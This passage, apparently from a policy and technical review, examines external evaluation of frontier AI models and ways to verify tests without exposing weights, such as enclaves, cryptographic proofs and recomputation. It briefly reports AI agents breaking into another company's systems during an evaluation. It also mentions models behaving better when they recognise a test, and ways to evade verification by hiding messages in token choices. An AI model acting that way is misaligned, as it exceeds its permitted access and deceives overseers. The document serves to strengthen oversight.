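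California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, focuses on disclosure. It requires leading developers to publish their safety policies and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to give evaluators access. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack did not qualify, because the definition centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

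The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, would require audits of the leading AI companies. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Developers' objections

Preventing theft is the most obvious reason to restrict access. Someone with a model's activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of it, and even token probabilities can reveal the width of its layers. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

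This is a good argument against sending weights to evaluators, but a weaker one against letting them use the model on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, and interfaces that return activations while the weights stay on the company's servers. The most sensitive work could take place on site, as it does in other industries. An evaluator may not need to see the weights at all if hardware or cryptography can verify a test.

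A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and the data used to fine-tune a model past its safeguards could help others do the same. Screening evaluators and limiting each one's access to what the task requires would reduce these risks. The developer's own staff already work with such models, so a few vetted outsiders probably add little to the existing risk.

Companies also fear that evaluators who work for several developers will carry know-how from one to another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nondisclosure agreements help, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Sharing logs of real use can also expose users' personal information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarize or analyze material too sensitive to show auditors directly, though the auditors would then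 need some way to check the summaries.

Hosting evaluators takes staff time, and longer assessments can delay a release. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce the burden. Several companies now face similar negotiations, so shared terms could save all of them work.

On-site work resolves much less of the conflict over publication. Employees can see a great deal but normally can't publish it, so an outsider with the same access and a right to publish has more freedom than they do. Developers have some reason to be cautious about granting both. Anthropic's stated worry about speeding up its rivals is partly a safety concern, since faster progress would leave everyone less time to prepare. But it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers can't tell which redactions were necessary. As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted report and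 giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. This would let someone other than the company and its evaluator check the evidence, though the public still couldn't.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

Developers can protect their secrets more easily if they give deep access to only a few evaluators. Goyal and colleagues contrast this with using many outside auditors, who have less access but are more independent. Using many auditors can make up for limited access when a problem shows up in a model's outputs. If 20 auditors each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding the problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, which only a very good embedded team could match.

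The calculation depends on the auditors being independent. Twenty groups that run the same public benchmark tend to miss the same things. More auditors don't help if the outputs show no trace of the problem, as in the manipulation task described earlier. Outsiders also couldn't have reconstructed how OpenAI's agents collaborated, because the transcripts were on OpenAI's servers.

Whether one kind of access can replace another depends on the task, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between two research groups. Charnock and colleagues say that the different kinds do not appear to be substitutes. For example, a hidden trigger planted in a model may be very hard to find through its outputs, even for someone who has all the training data. Goyal and colleagues measured cases in which extra queries or computing power did make up for limited access. A company that refuses to share activations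 could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but the same offer would be of little use to someone investigating deception.

A small group of insiders may share the same blind spots, depend on the host company's goodwill and have too little influence to change a decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

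Embedded teams could also give outside researchers tests to repeat. Suppose an embedded team finds from a model's activations that the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. The team may not be able to publish the activations, but it could publish pairs of prompts that bring out the difference. Anyone with ordinary access could then run the prompts on the released model and see whether its behavior changes, although they would have to trust the team's explanation.

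## Checking an evaluation without receiving the weights

Embedded evaluators can reach conclusions that nobody outside the company can check. Cryptography and special hardware can reduce this problem by letting the developer provide evidence that a particular test ran on a particular model while keeping the weights secret. Unlike the statistical tests of hosted services, these methods need the developer's cooperation.

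Evaluators often have secrets to protect too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that test items can leak into training data, and that some contain dangerous information. It gives the example of OpenAI's o3, whose testers used only the "semi-private" questions of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI. Sending the fully private ones through OpenAI's interface would have exposed them.

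### Committing to a set of weights

The developer can start by publishing a hash of the weight files before the test. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but anyone later given access to a set of files can hash them and check whether they are the ones the developer committed to.

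Many systems use a Merkle tree, which splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash remains. The developer can reveal one block and prove that it belongs to the committed model. With a million blocks, the proof takes about 20 extra hashes.

A commitment alone proves very little about an evaluation, because the developer could publish the hash of one model and answer the questions with another. An evaluator therefore also needs evidence that the committed weights produced the answers. The commitment doesn't cover the system prompt, filters or decoding settings unless the developer commits to those as well. It also doesn't show where the weights came from. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) notes that even people who have a model's weights usually can't verify that the disclosed training procedure produced them.

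### A test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer, whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes certificates that let anyone recognize a genuine signature. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can share an enclave:

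1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the test items and any grading code. One of them rents and starts the enclave, which gives that party no special power except to switch it off.
2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software. The chip signs a report of these hashes, which is the attestation. The report also contains a new encryption key for the session.
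3. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. They also check that the report includes a random number they have just sent, which rules out an old report.
4. Both upload their material through encrypted connections. Each reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may black out trade secrets, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
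5. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result to the agreed recipients. It then shuts down, which destroys its memory keys.

A hash of the enclave's software is informative only if people know what the software does. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code and get exactly the same file, so a single person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

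OpenMined, which develops the PySyft software behind this procedure, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. That test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot was much more realistic. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, and the nonprofit AVERI supplied prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that the benchmark organization MLCommons had never shown to any model. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts.

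The model ran on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a trillion-weight model. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to clusters of GPUs. They did not measure the extra computation in the pilot, but cite NVIDIA's figure of under 5 percent. They think legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the hardware.

An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud operator and the chip maker not conspiring against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Some of its code for running Gemini was also proprietary, so nobody outside could inspect it or restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. The pilot shows that two organizations can complete such a test, but it is weaker evidence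 that the prompts would have been safe from a dishonest developer. Many of the paper's contributors work at Google.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version that also publishes its result. Their enclave releases one overall score, with a signed statement of the hashes of the model, audit code and test data that produced it. The statement goes into a public log. The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPU enclaves could reduce the cost from about 48 times that of the ordinary GPU to about five times.

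If a developer has to shrink a model to fit it in an enclave, Schnabl and colleagues propose shrinking it inside an enclave too. That enclave then signs a statement linking the hashes of the full model and the small copy. The statement proves that the small copy came from the full model, but the two may still behave differently. In one case, shrinking a model by quantization lowered its MMLU score from 58.9 to 51.4 percent.

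### Proving the computation mathematically

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip maker. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, y the output, r the random seed, W the weights behind a published commitment, and F the exact procedure for running the model. A zero-knowledge proof establishes the claim without revealing W.

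The proof expresses the computation as a huge number of equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them. Suppose a provider reports the results of four sums. The verifier multiplies each result by a random number, adds the products and checks only the total. If one result is wrong, the total will almost certainly be wrong too. Real systems apply this idea repeatedly, so the verifier does far less computation than running the model required.

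The equations have to hold exactly, but the results of floating-point arithmetic depend on the order of the additions. Designers therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. The proof system also works with remainders after division by a prime number, so a dishonest provider could try to swap numbers that have the same remainder, such as 2 and 9 if the prime were 7. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and its equations include limits that keep every total below it.

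Proofs have become much faster. An earlier system needed close to 15 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Sable proved a 4,096-token run of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving one such run for each of the 1,319 GSM8K questions would take about 34 hours and cost about $84. This is affordable for a one-off evaluation, but a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, so few companies would pay to prove every answer. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends the system for open-weight models.

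In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights. It is probably the largest demonstration so far, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already presented a provable version of a DeepSeek model. Solberg reports that FlashProve handled Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400.7 billion weights, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100. At that speed, each batch of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens takes nearly four minutes. By default, each proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each token to be the top choice. Sable covers the whole reply, including random sampling and the decision to stop.

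South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* how to package such proofs into a certificate that a model with secret weights reached a stated benchmark score. For a language model, the certificate would apply to the whole-number version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 32B ranked the same next token highest as the 16-bit original at only 86.3 percent of positions. But its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on GSM8K, so the difference may matter little for an average score. It matters more for claims about individual answers, unless the developer also serves the whole-number version to users.

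Some researchers save computing time by proving only a random sample of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every activation. The verifier picks one output value, asks for the activations and weights that produced it, and redoes that small calculation. It then picks one of those activations and repeats the process until it reaches the input. Proofs take milliseconds instead of minutes. However, the method is designed to catch models that behave very differently from the promised one, and it reveals the values it checks.

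Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, applies sampling to the ordinary floating-point model, allowing each checked step a small rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is faulty, k random checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If half of the computation is faulty, 20 checks will all miss the faults about once in a million times. Song's strictest mode uses 315 checks because a dishonest provider could retry in private until the sample missed the faults. Even then, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time under the default settings. A proof for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds in a less strict mode, so the method is still far from practical for large models.

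### Recomputation by a trusted party

If a government institute or another trusted party holds a copy of the weights, it can rerun a sample of the developer's answers and tell everyone else whether they match. Reruns often differ slightly even when the developer is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the provider and the verifier share the random seed.

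Many inference programs sample a token by adding random noise to each logit and choosing the highest total:

aᵢ = zᵢ + T · gᵢ

The logit zᵢ and temperature T are as before, and gᵢ is noise generated from the seed. Since both sides have the same seed, they add the same noise. The verifier takes the provider's token and calculates how far its total falls below the highest one:

δ = max(a) − a(provider's token)

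With the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1 at temperature 1, adding noise of 0.2, 2.15 and 0.5 gives totals of 4.2, 4.15 and 1.5, so the verifier expects the first token. If the provider returned the second token, δ is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned the third, δ is 2.7, which rounding almost certainly can't explain. Without the seed, the third token would look like an ordinary random draw with a 4 percent chance.

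The verifier caps very large values of δ and averages δ over many tokens. It sets the alarm threshold using honest runs, which can include runs on different GPUs. It can process a finished answer in a single pass, which typically processes tokens three to five times as fast as writing the answer did.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In honest runs, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the model's record of earlier tokens was stored at 8 bits. When they pooled honest runs from different GPUs, the basic score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the hardware matched.

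In another version, the provider also sends a compressed copy of some activations, and two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit version of the model. But this shows only that the promised model processed the text, not that it generated it, because a provider could generate the text another way and then run it through the model to get the right activations.

Averages also leave some room for cheating. Cankaya considers rival countries that want to verify an agreement to limit AI development. Someone could hide messages in token choices that look like rounding differences, or run extra work on a monitored server. If the provider logs the conditions needed to repeat a run exactly, the verifier can demand an exact repeat, which leaves no rounding differences to disguise such messages.

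### Running inspection code remotely

None of these proofs lets an outside evaluator train a probe or steer a model. To do either, the evaluator can send code to the developer's machines and receive only the results. With PySyft, the developer first publishes a mock model that accepts the same commands as the real one. The evaluator writes and debugs the code on the mock model, then submits it for approval. For example, the code might train a probe for deception on the real model's activations and return a single AUROC, while the activations stay on the server.

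Returning so little information protects the developer but slows exploration. An evaluator who sees a surprising score can't look through the activations for an explanation without getting approval for more code. The developer can also learn what the evaluator is looking for by reading the code. On an ordinary server, the evaluator has to trust that the developer loaded the right weights, so running the code in an enclave that checks the weights' hash would be safer. The Gemini pilot tested the model only through its answers, so it did not show how well this approach works for inspecting activations.

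| Method | What it verifies | Whom users must trust | Reported cost | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Whether files match the committed ones | Whoever hashes the files | Negligible | None |
| Secure enclave | Which model, code and test items produced a result | The chip maker and cloud operator | Under 5% extra by NVIDIA's figure; 48 times a GPU's cost in a prototype without one | Possible, if both sides approve the code |
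| Full cryptographic proof | That a whole-number version of the model produced the tokens | The proof system and its software | 41 to 50 times the computing time for Sable | None |
| Sampled proof | That a random sample of the steps is correct | The proof system, and evidence that cheating leaves detectable faults | From milliseconds to several minutes | Only the values the proof reveals |
| Recomputation with DiFR | That the tokens fit the stated model, settings and seed | The party with the copy | One pass through the model per answer checked | Full for that party, none for others |
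| Remote inspection | The results of approved code | The developer, unless an enclave runs the code | Mainly staff time for review | Whatever the developer approves |

### Valid tests and deployed systems

Any of these methods can certify the score of a bad test. Running SWE-Bench Pro in an enclave, for example, would produce a signed score that still counted the benchmark's broken tasks. Keeping test items secret makes such faults harder to find, because fewer people can look for them. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the public log contains a hash of the test data. An evaluator who retires a test could therefore publish the items, and reviewers could check them against the hash to confirm that they were the ones used.

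The developer might also deploy a different model from the one it submitted for testing. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have a commercial incentive to do this, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues extend their protocol to users. Before a session, a new enclave hashes the model and continues only if the hash matches the one in the audit log. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. A user outside such a session doesn't have this assurance, even if the developer's published hash is correct.

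Even with the same weights, a product can differ from the system that was evaluated. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service whose attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt. An evaluator could test that combination, and users could confirm that they were getting it. For an agent, the attestation would also have to cover its tools and memory, and the web pages it reads could still change.
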